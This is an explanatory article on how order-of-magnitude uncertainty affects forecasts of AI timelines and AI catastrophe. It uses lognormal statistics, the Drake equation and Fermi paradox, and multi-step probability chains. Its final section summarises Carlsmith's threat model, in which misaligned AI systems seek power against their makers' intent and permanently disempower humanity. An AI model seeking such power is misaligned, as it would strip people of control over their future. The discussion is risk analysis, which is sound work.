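# Order-of-magnitude uncertainty in forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

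## Forecasts whose inputs span many factors of ten

Forecasts of AI timelines estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most paid work, and forecasts of AI risk estimate the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe. Forecasters in both fields often work from a few inputs, and for some of those inputs nobody can say with confidence which power of ten is right. For example, a forecaster might try to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could run a company. Researchers measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The forecaster might conclude that the answer could plausibly be 10^26 FLOP or 10^32 FLOP, which is a million times more.

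If 10^26 operations is the right figure, companies can already carry out a large enough training run. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, at nearly 10^27 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) relayed a statement by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations.

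If 10^32 FLOP is right, the wait is long and its length is uncertain. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, going from 10^27 to 10^32 would take a little over seven years. But growth may slow. In an earlier study of the limits on scaling, Epoch AI estimated that chip supply could support a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, which is still a factor of 20 to 1,000 below 10^32. If growth slowed to 50% a year from now on, the same increase would take about 28 years.

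A range of six powers of ten is modest for this field. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 framework, which compares AI training with the human brain and with evolution, combines estimates with medians from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's guide to it.

### Orders of magnitude, percentiles and intervals

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity uncertain by three orders of magnitude could be a thousand times larger or smaller than the best guess. Such quantities are nearly impossible to draw on an ordinary (linear) scale. Bhatia gives 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1 in 2018, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 10^27 for Astra. If Astra's bar on a chart were one metre tall, GPT-4's would be about two centimetres tall and GPT-1's about 18 nanometres, too short to see. A logarithmic scale plots the exponent instead, so that equal distances stand for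 equal ratios. The three models sit at about 19.3, 25.3 and 27 on this scale, and a reader can easily see that most of the proportional growth came before GPT-4.

Forecasters use percentiles to describe their uncertainty about such a number. The 5th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 50th percentile is the median. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Percentiles carry over to a logarithmic scale, so if the median requirement is 10^29 FLOP, the median of its base-10 logarithm is 29. Averages do not carry over this way, which causes much of the trouble in this field.

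A forecast's interval covers only the uncertainty in the inputs that the forecaster varied. When Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, its 80% intervals reflected uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. It varied other assumptions in separate scenarios, which gave about 10 such models by 2027 in the conservative case and about 80 in the aggressive case. A reader who treated one scenario's interval as the full uncertainty would have been much too confident.

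### How the mean leaves the median

A lognormal distribution is a bell curve over a number's exponent instead of the number itself. Forecasters usually choose it for quantities that must be positive and whose estimates could be off by large factors. It also has a mathematical basis, because when many independent positive factors multiply, their logarithms add, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. But a lognormal may not fit a forecaster's actual uncertainty about the exponent, which may be lopsided, or may have two humps because two rival theories give different answers.

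The standard deviation measures the width of a bell curve. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre, and 90% within 1.645. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the true value has about a 68% chance of being within a factor of ten of the median in either direction, and a 90% chance of being within a factor of 44.

The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities. On a lognormal distribution it is higher than the median, and an example with three values shows why. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. The median is 10, and the other two values are each a factor of ten away from it. The mean is 37, because 100 is 90 above the median while 1 is only 9 below it.

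For the full distribution the gap has an exact formula. If the base-10 logarithm of a quantity has a standard deviation of s, then

mean ÷ median = 10^(½ × ln 10 × s²) ≈ 10^(1.15 × s²)

where ln 10, the natural logarithm of ten, is about 2.303. The spread enters as its square. Doubling s therefore raises the ratio to its fourth power, which is how a gap of 14 turns into a gap of 40,000.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 90% interval: median divided and multiplied by | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the truth lies below the mean |
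|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 72% |
| 1 | 44 | 14 | 88% |
| 2 | 1,950 | 40,000 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 86,000 | 23 billion | 99.97% |

If a forecaster's 90% interval for the training requirement is 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP, a lognormal distribution fitted to it has a median of 10^29 FLOP and a standard deviation of about 1.8 orders of magnitude. The mean is about 7 × 10^32 FLOP, which is above the top of the interval. Half of that mean comes from requirements above about 5 × 10^36 FLOP, which have a probability of roughly one in 75,000 under the distribution.

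Nobody has an informed opinion about that region, yet the mean depends on it. If the forecaster rules out requirements above 10^34, the distribution loses only 0.3% of its probability and the median hardly moves, but the mean falls by a factor of about 14. Two people can therefore agree on the median and the 90% interval while their means differ by more than a factor of ten.

Whether to use the mean FLOP or the mean exponent depends on what is being forecast. An electricity bill is proportional to the FLOP used, so the expected bill depends on the mean FLOP. But when compute grows by a steady factor each year, every extra order of magnitude adds the same number of years to the wait (about 1.4 at fivefold growth), so the expected wait depends on the mean exponent. A forecaster who first averages the FLOP and then looks up the year will get a date that is far too late.

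### Uncertain quantities and uncertain probabilities

The quantities discussed so far, such as FLOP, yearly growth factors and the length of the tasks that an AI can do, are positive and have no fixed ceiling. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 20% can be too low by at most a factor of five, whereas an estimate of 10^29 FLOP may be too low by a factor of a thousand.

Probabilities near zero can differ by large factors, which the percentage scale makes hard to notice. The gap between 0.1% and 0.001% is about a tenth of a percentage point, the same as the gap between 50% and 50.1%, but 0.1% is a hundred times 0.001%. Given a thousand independent hazards, the chance that at least one occurs is 63% if each has a 0.1% chance, and 1% if each has a 0.001% chance.

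Odds and log odds deal with both problems. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 0.001% means odds of 1 to 99,999. Odds have no upper limit, and their logarithm has no upper or lower limit. In base 10, the log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about −3 at 0.1%, about −5 at 0.001% and about +3 at 99.9%. On this scale 0.1% and 0.001% are about two units apart, while 50% and 50.1% are less than 0.002 apart.

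Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed a simpler version for the general public, the base-10 logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. An event that is certain to happen scores 0, having one's birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, and being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4. Because the scores of independent events add up, lightning on one's birthday scores 8.0, close to the 8.1 for a Powerball lottery jackpot. Ritchie applied the scale to NASA, whose head spoke in 2000 of lowering the chance of a major Space Shuttle failure from one in 200 to one in 10,000 and eventually to one in 1,000,000, which correspond to scores of 2.3, 4.0 and 6.0. The scale works well for rare events but barely distinguishes between likely ones, since 99% and 99.9% both score almost exactly 0. Log odds distinguish probabilities near one as well as they do those near zero, which matters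 for catastrophe estimates because some forecasters put the chance near zero and others put it near one.

People can also be unsure about a probability itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one argument, if sound, implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and that a rival argument implies 0.001%, and gives each an even chance of being sound. The overall probability is then the arithmetic mean of the two, 0.0505%, and nearly all of it comes from the larger figure. The mean has a special role here that it lacks for FLOP, because for a single event it is the forecaster's probability.

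The ceiling at 1 also limits how far the mean can exceed the median. If a forecast has a median of 0.1% and a normal distribution over the log odds with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean probability is about 1%, ten times the median. With a standard deviation of two orders, the mean is about 8%. A lognormal distribution over the probability itself would give a meaningless 4,000% in the second case. Even with the ceiling, greater uncertainty alone can raise the mean from 0.1% to 8% while the median stays the same.

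### Models, simulations and scores

Training compute counts only the arithmetic operations used in training, but better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. For example, a run of 10^27 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^28 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Any stated requirement needs a reference date, because otherwise two people who both name 10^32 effective FLOP may mean different amounts. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, uses effective compute but acknowledges that reducing algorithmic progress to a single number is a weakness, since an improvement may help more at one scale of training than at another.

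Other forecasts start from an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

When a model has several uncertain inputs, its builders usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw every input at random from its distribution, compute the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the inputs. However many draws they take, it does not reflect structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form. *GATE* has both kinds. Its users can change parameters such as the returns to research spending, the limits on hardware efficiency and the compute needed for full automation. They cannot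 make data a bottleneck or let new kinds of work appear as old ones disappear, because the model leaves out data and fixes the set of tasks in advance.

Two scores are standard for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. The log score penalises a very small probability for an event that then occurs much more heavily than the Brier score does.

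### From a range to a decision

A forecaster who has a range of 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP for a compute requirement still has most of the work to do. The range may have come from an expert, who might have given a different one if asked for a single best guess, for percentiles, or for a chance of "one in" some number. If the requirement is one of several inputs, the forecaster has to decide whether to multiply best guesses or whole distributions, and has to consider whether the inputs tend to err together. Other experts will give answers orders of magnitude away, and averaging their probabilities can produce a very different result from averaging their log odds. Once some of the forecasts have come due, someone has to judge whether a wide distribution was honest or merely useless. A company or government may have to act before then, using a distribution whose median and mean support different policies.

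## What the mathematics says about multiplying best guesses

Many forecasts multiply several uncertain numbers. The computation in a training run, for instance, is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. The quickest method is to multiply one best guess, or point estimate, for each number. This sometimes gives exactly the right answer and sometimes misses by dozens of orders of magnitude, depending on what kind of guess the forecaster uses and what they want to know about the product.

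### How the spread of a product grows

When factors multiply, their logarithms add. Two factors are independent if learning the value of one would tell the forecaster nothing about the other. For n independent factors the variances of the logarithms (the squares of their standard deviations) also add:

variance of the log product = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If a forecast multiplies six independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude (a 90% interval of a factor of 6.6 either way), the variance of the log product is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and its standard deviation is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. This is only about 2.4 times the standard deviation of a single factor, because some of the guesses will be too high while others are too low. A forecaster who instead multiplies all six low ends, and then all six high ends, gets a range of a factor of 86,000 in each direction,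 while the true 90% interval is a factor of about 100. The forecaster's range is too wide because all six factors would fall below their 5th percentiles only once in 64 million times.

Independence is often a poor assumption. Someone who overestimates how fast chips will improve may well overestimate how fast algorithms will improve too. The correlation r measures this tendency, from 0 for none to 1 for factors that always err together in proportion. The variance of a sum then has an extra term for every ordered pair of factors. With n factors of equal spread s, there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) pairs that each contribute rs², so

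variance of the log product = ns² + n(n − 1)rs² = ns²(1 + (n − 1)r)

For the six factors above, a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the variance by 3.5 and raises the standard deviation from 1.2 to 2.3 orders of magnitude. The consequences below assume that the logarithms follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 90% interval: median divided and multiplied by | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the median |
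|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 103 | 53 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 710 | 2,800 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 5,900 | 1.1 million | 9.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 86,000 | 23 billion | 16% |

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many factors, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of factors. Quadrupling the number of factors doubles the spread if they are uncorrelated, but nearly quadruples it if they are positively correlated and there are already many of them.

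### What a product of best guesses gets right

Multiplying point estimates can be justified if the estimates are means and the factors are independent, because the product of the means then equals the mean of the product. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 100, so each has a mean of 50.5. The four equally likely products are 1, 100, 100 and 10,000, and their average is 2,550.25, which is 50.5 squared. The rule holds for any number of independent factors and for distributions of any shape, as long as the means are finite. A forecaster who wants only an expected value can therefore multiply the means instead of running a simulation.

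The defence fails if the best guesses are medians. When people give a typical value for a very uncertain quantity, it is usually closer to the median than to the mean. For lognormal factors, the product of the medians is the median of the product, not its expected value. In the six-factor example, each factor's mean is 1.94 times its median, so multiplying the medians underestimates the expected value by a factor of 1.94 to the sixth power, or 53, the ratio in the first row of the table.

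Even for means, the rule fails when the factors are correlated. The mean of a product of two factors equals the product of their means plus their covariance, which is positive when they tend to be high together. If the two factors above always took the same value, their product would be 1 or 10,000, with a mean of 5,000.5 instead of 2,550.25. In the six-factor example with a correlation of 0.5, the true mean is about 21,000 times the product of the means.

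Dividing by an uncertain quantity also needs care. If a component is equally likely to cost $1 or $100, a budget of $100 buys either 100 components or one, which averages to 50.5. But dividing the budget by the mean price gives about two.

Finally, a forecaster cannot work out from a correct mean alone how likely the quantity is to cross some threshold. In an example from the blogger Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none.

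### The Fermi paradox

Alexander was explaining *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet people have seen no trace of any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that this paradox comes from multiplying point estimates. Forecasters have since applied the paper's method to AI catastrophe.

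Discussions of the paradox usually start from the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, as a product of seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life arises on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, and intelligence develops on a fraction f_i of the planets with life. A fraction f_c of the intelligent civilisations become detectable, and they stay detectable for L years on average.

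Sandberg and colleagues first give a toy example with nine invented factors, whose product is the chance that a given star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the rest. Multiplying the point estimates of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If the chance were one in a billion, the probability of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10^−44. But when they drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

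The expected number of civilisations is exactly 100, because each 0.1 is a mean and the factors are independent. The mistake is to treat the chance per star as known. The probability of an empty galaxy falls exponentially as the expected number of civilisations rises, so its average over all the draws comes almost entirely from draws in which that number is small. Such draws are common, since the median chance per star is about 9 × 10^−11, a tenth of the mean, and in about 19% of draws the chance is below one in 200 billion.

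Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to the published literature. They found dozens of estimates of N, ranging from 3 × 10^−4 to 10^8, with 64% above 100. They broke these down into estimates of the seven factors, drew one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below 1 (confidence interval 27% to 52%). About 10% were below 10^−10 (confidence interval 0.2% to 20%), which they took to mean that humanity is alone in the observable universe. They treated the galaxy as empty whenever N was below 1. This is an approximation, because N is an expected number and even an N of 1 leaves a 37% chance that the galaxy is empty, but they found that it changed the total probability of an empty galaxy by only about 1%.

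Sandberg (2018), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, answered the objection that this method treats overconfident guesses as data. He agreed that the published ranges are too narrow and lean towards optimism, but argued that this makes the exercise conservative, because wider, less optimistic ranges would make an empty galaxy more probable. He also pointed out that drawing each factor separately removes a correlation, since some authors are optimistic about every factor and others are pessimistic about every factor. By the formula above, such a positive correlation widens the spread of N, so removing it should, if anything, have worked against his conclusion.

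For their main calculation, Sandberg and colleagues chose distributions to reflect the state of scientific knowledge. Six of the seven are log-uniform, meaning that every order of magnitude within the range is equally likely. The exception is f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises. To derive it, they started with the expected number of times life begins on a planet, which is the rate per unit of volume and time multiplied by the volume of suitable material and the time available. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, the volume by 20 or more, and the rate by far more than either. If life requires a large molecule to fall into the right arrangement by chance, the expected wait grows exponentially with the molecule's size, and nobody knows what size is needed. They gave the expected number a lognormal distribution, with a median of one origin of life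 per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and converted it into a fraction between 0 and 1.

The table gives their ranges, along with the median and mean that each range implies.

| Factor | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year (R\*) | 1 to 100 | 10 | 21 |
| Fraction with planets (f_p) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per system (n_e) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
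| Fraction with life (f_l) | from the lognormal rate | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Fraction with intelligence (f_i) | 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| Fraction detectable (f_c) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Years detectable (L) | 100 to 10 billion | 1 million | 540 million |
| Product of the column | | 2,000 | 28 million |

In the simulation, N had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance of being below 1 and a nearly 38% chance of being below 10^−10. The product of the factors' means is close to the mean of N, as it should be for independent factors. The product of their medians, 2,000, is neither the mean nor the median of N, because f_l is very lopsided on a logarithmic scale. It cannot rise above 1 but can fall by a hundred orders of magnitude. A reader could not tell from either product that the galaxy is about as likely as not to be empty.

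Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how much the absence of visible aliens should change these figures. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the 52% only to 53%. Accepting that no civilisation has ever spread to our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%. In the second case, the median of f_l falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10^−38, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stays at about a million years. Similarly, when evidence shows that any product of independent factors is smaller than expected, most of the correction falls on the most uncertain factor. If the factors are lognormal, each one's share of the correction, in orders of magnitude, is proportional to the variance of its logarithm.

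### Disputes over the inputs

The results depend heavily on the origin of life (f_l). When Sandberg and colleagues fixed every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, uncertainty in f_l alone still gave a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10^−10. If f_l instead had the same distribution as f_i, from 0.001 to 1, the lowest possible value of N would be 10^−8, so the model would never produce an empty observable universe. The chance that N is below 1 would be about a quarter.

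In *Where is everybody?*, Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model and called the range for the origin of life implausibly large. It wrote that the distribution in effect makes life arise on either almost every habitable planet or almost none. The chance that N is below 1 was 17% when Lumina fixed f_l at 16%, and 23% when it used a milder distribution for f_l that averages about 9%. Under these alternatives, an empty galaxy is still quite possible, but the chance of an empty observable universe is close to zero.

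Lumina also considered what would happen if scientists found microbes on Saturn's moon Titan. With its version of the original distribution, the chance that N is below 1 would drop from 48.5% to 6.6%, almost exactly the figure for a model in which life always arises. With f_l fixed at 16%, the chance would drop only from 17% to 12.7%. It seems odd that one discovery in our solar system should nearly settle how common life is. A forecaster who would not react so strongly to the news should not start from such an extreme distribution.

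The 48.5% should have been 52%, and Lumina could not explain the difference. Baak and Snoek (2026) had the same problem in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, getting 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe, where the original paper has 52% and 38%. The likely cause is a confusion of units. Lumina's formula has a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which is 21.7 orders of magnitude, while the original paper specifies 50 orders of magnitude. The narrower spread gives about 48% and 27%, and the wider one about 52% and 39%. If this is right, the range that Lumina found implausible was less than half as wide, in orders of magnitude, as the one in the original paper.

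Baak and Snoek mainly object that the model leaves out the one civilisation known to exist. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of even one existing would be under 5%, so they rule out such values. This lowers the chance that N is below 1 from 48% to 32%, and the corresponding chance for the whole observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. Sandberg and colleagues instead follow the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life arose, so their own existence is little evidence of how often it does. Baak and Snoek accept that philosophers and statisticians still dispute the matter. The tenfold difference in the result for the universe therefore depends on this dispute about evidence, which no choice of input ranges can settle.

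In his blog post, Sandberg described the inputs as "to some degree a caricature of current knowledge" and argued that the conclusions come from the width of the uncertainty, not its details. This holds fairly well for the galaxy, where the alternatives above put the chance that N is below 1 between 17% and 52%, but not for the observable universe, where they range from practically zero to 38%.

### What a simulation cannot repair

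A simulation cannot make up for missing knowledge about its inputs. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, warned risk analysts that the method usually requires either a lot of data or assumptions in place of data. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya noted that critics of probabilistic risk assessment often complain that the input distributions it needs are unavailable. Nobody has measured how often life begins, so the range of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement. With a million draws, the random error on the 52% would be about 0.05 percentage points, but replacing the judgement with one of Lumina's milder ones moves the figure by around 30 points, and more draws would not reduce that difference. Running the model with several rival ranges and publishing all the answers, as Lumina did, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice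 of range.

The modeller also has to decide how the inputs depend on one another, which Ferson and Gray (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty propagation*, list among the requirements of a Monte Carlo simulation. Sandberg and colleagues treated the seven factors as uncorrelated. They tested two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, and found modest effects. The variance formula suggests why correlation matters so little in their model. The origin of life contributes a variance of 2,500 and the other six factors together contribute about 7, so even perfect correlation among all seven would raise the total spread only from 50 orders of magnitude to about 55. Correlation can matter much more in a forecast with six equally uncertain inputs. If each has a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the forecaster has no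 idea how they are correlated, the spread of the product could be anywhere from zero to three orders of magnitude.

Correlations can also be negative, often because people draw the line between two factors in different places. Sandberg and colleagues observe that much of the disagreement about n_e, the number of habitable planets, is about which requirements for life belong in it and which belong in f_l. An author who requires oceans and a large moon before calling a planet habitable will give a low n_e and should give a higher f_l. If a simulation pairs this author's n_e with the f_l of someone who counts every rocky planet at the right distance from its star, it counts the same obstacles twice.

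The formula itself may be wrong, and then better inputs do not help. The Drake equation gives a long-run average for the whole galaxy and leaves out how far away the civilisations are and how long people have been listening. Spahn and Teufl (2026) therefore argue in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox would remain unresolved even if all seven factors were known. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random, forwards or backwards, between four stages that range from no life to a civilisation that can send and receive signals between stars. They use the model to estimate the chance that a signal from within some maximum distance has reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which people could have noticed one.

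Spahn and Teufl ran this model with 100,000 random settings. If 60% of stars have a habitable planet, the median upper bound on the chance of contact is about 42%. It falls to about 5% when they keep only the settings in which life takes roughly as long to reach that last stage as it did on Earth. So even a galaxy with many civilisations could easily seem silent, and no set of ranges for the Drake factors would reveal that possibility. But they also had to choose ranges for their own settings, and the medians depend on those ranges.

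## Chains of conditional probabilities in estimates of AI catastrophe

Many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have the same form as the Drake equation. The forecaster lists the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, gives each one a probability, and multiplies the probabilities together. Each extra step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, because no probability exceeds 1.

The method rests on the chain rule of probability. For three steps A, B and C,

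P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds even when events influence one another, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier events have happened. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, half of the rainy days are windy, and 20% of all days are windy. The chance that a day is both rainy and windy is 30% × 50% = 15%. Multiplying 30% by the overall 20% gives 6%, which is too low because wind and rain tend to occur together.

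Critics of these estimates accept the rule but doubt that people can supply the conditional probabilities it needs, or that the catastrophe requires every step on the list.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He called these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. In his report, an aligned system is one that does not seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

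The table gives his probability for each step and the running product. It also gives the median probabilities that a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, assigned to the same steps in 2023.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
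| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

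Carlsmith gave the third step only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many alignment problems, and expected regulation and liability to make developers wary of doubtful systems. He also gave the fifth step 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still falls far short of disempowering everyone.

He treated the result of about 5% as tentative. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to several steps can produce a revision of that size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, to about 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would have doubled the product.

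The superforecasters thought the first three steps were more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. Their median estimates for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole chain was 1%. This gap could arise even if every forecaster were consistent, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. It could also mean that people give lower estimates when they work through steps than when they judge the outcome directly.

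Some readers thought even 5% was too low. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted for comments, one of them pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and saw no grounds for so much confidence. The objection is a useful check, even though it does not identify a faulty step, because a forecaster who feels unsure about every link in a chain can reach a very confident conclusion without noticing.

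### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Longer chains can give much smaller probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied the method to the arrival of AGI by a given date instead of to a catastrophe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any task a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a high bar for "transformative" that would exclude both an expensive superhuman system and a cheap one with uneven abilities. They split the route into ten steps covering software, hardware, and social and political conditions, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Their estimates ranged from 16% to 95% and multiplied to 0.4%.

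The product can be this small even if every step is more likely than not. Ten steps of 58% each also multiply to 0.4%. To reach 10%, each step would need a probability of about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that any set of probabilities giving more than 10% would be unreasonably high.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% probability to the first step, the invention of suitable algorithms. One critic, in the discussion of the paper, asked what this step covered, because a 40% chance of failure seemed surprisingly high if it meant algorithms that would work given unlimited time and computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of both. That definition makes 60% easier to defend, but it brings the first step close to later ones about how fast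 an AGI learns and what it costs to run. A forecaster could easily count the same difficulty twice, as happens in the Drake equation when people disagree about what makes a planet habitable.

The same critic thought the chain included unnecessary requirements. In the critic's view, AI learns much more slowly than people do and will probably transform the economy long before it can learn as quickly. If so, a step that requires fast learning should not be among the probabilities multiplied together.

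Another reader objected that the steps are positively correlated, because cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed about the correlation but said they had already allowed for it. Their 46% for the expansion of chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and without that assumption they would have given a much lower figure. This answers the objection in principle, but whether 46% is high enough for a world that has just learned to make cheap AGI is a matter of judgement.

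The steps after the first five are about avoiding events, such as wars, that could derail progress. A further objection was that if the first five all happen by 2043, they will probably happen only just before then, leaving little time for such events afterwards. The objection seems sound, but accepting it in full would only raise the estimate from 0.4% to about 1%, the product of the first five steps. Most of the disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders must therefore come from the technical steps.

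### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, had attacked this style of reasoning in 2016. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

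Yudkowsky called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three habits:

- People do not really condition on the earlier stages. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much their view of the world would have changed if several surprising things had already happened.
- People avoid high probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. A list of middling probabilities will drive any outcome towards zero if it is long enough, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage.
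- People forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages are not necessary.

The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Traders in the 2016 markets had also seen months of polls and primary results, so part of the gap between 25% and 74% reflects news that Silver could not have had in August 2015. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* makes a more careful case. It accepts that a low starting probability may have been reasonable, and says the error was probably the claim that a Trump who had survived four stages would still have at best an even chance at each of the next two.

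An artificial example shows how much this kind of error can matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If the six uncertainties are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7%. If instead one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes all six probabilities high or all six low, the chance is the average of 0.9 to the sixth power (53%) and 0.3 to the sixth power (0.07%), or 26.6%.

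A forecaster can reach the same 26.6% by conditioning each step on the earlier ones. The first step has a probability of 60%. If it happens, the high case becomes three times as likely as the low one, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. The probability of the second step is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. The same calculation gives 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% for the remaining four steps, and the six probabilities multiply to 26.6%. A forecaster who assigns 60% to every step, because each looks 60% likely today, gets an estimate that is too low by a factor of nearly six.

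The table compares the two cases, treating each combination of high and low probabilities as a possible world with its own level of risk.

| | Unrelated steps | Steps that are high or low together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the risk | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Share of worlds with a risk below 1% | 34% | 50% |
| Share of worlds with a risk above 35% | 1.6% | 50% |

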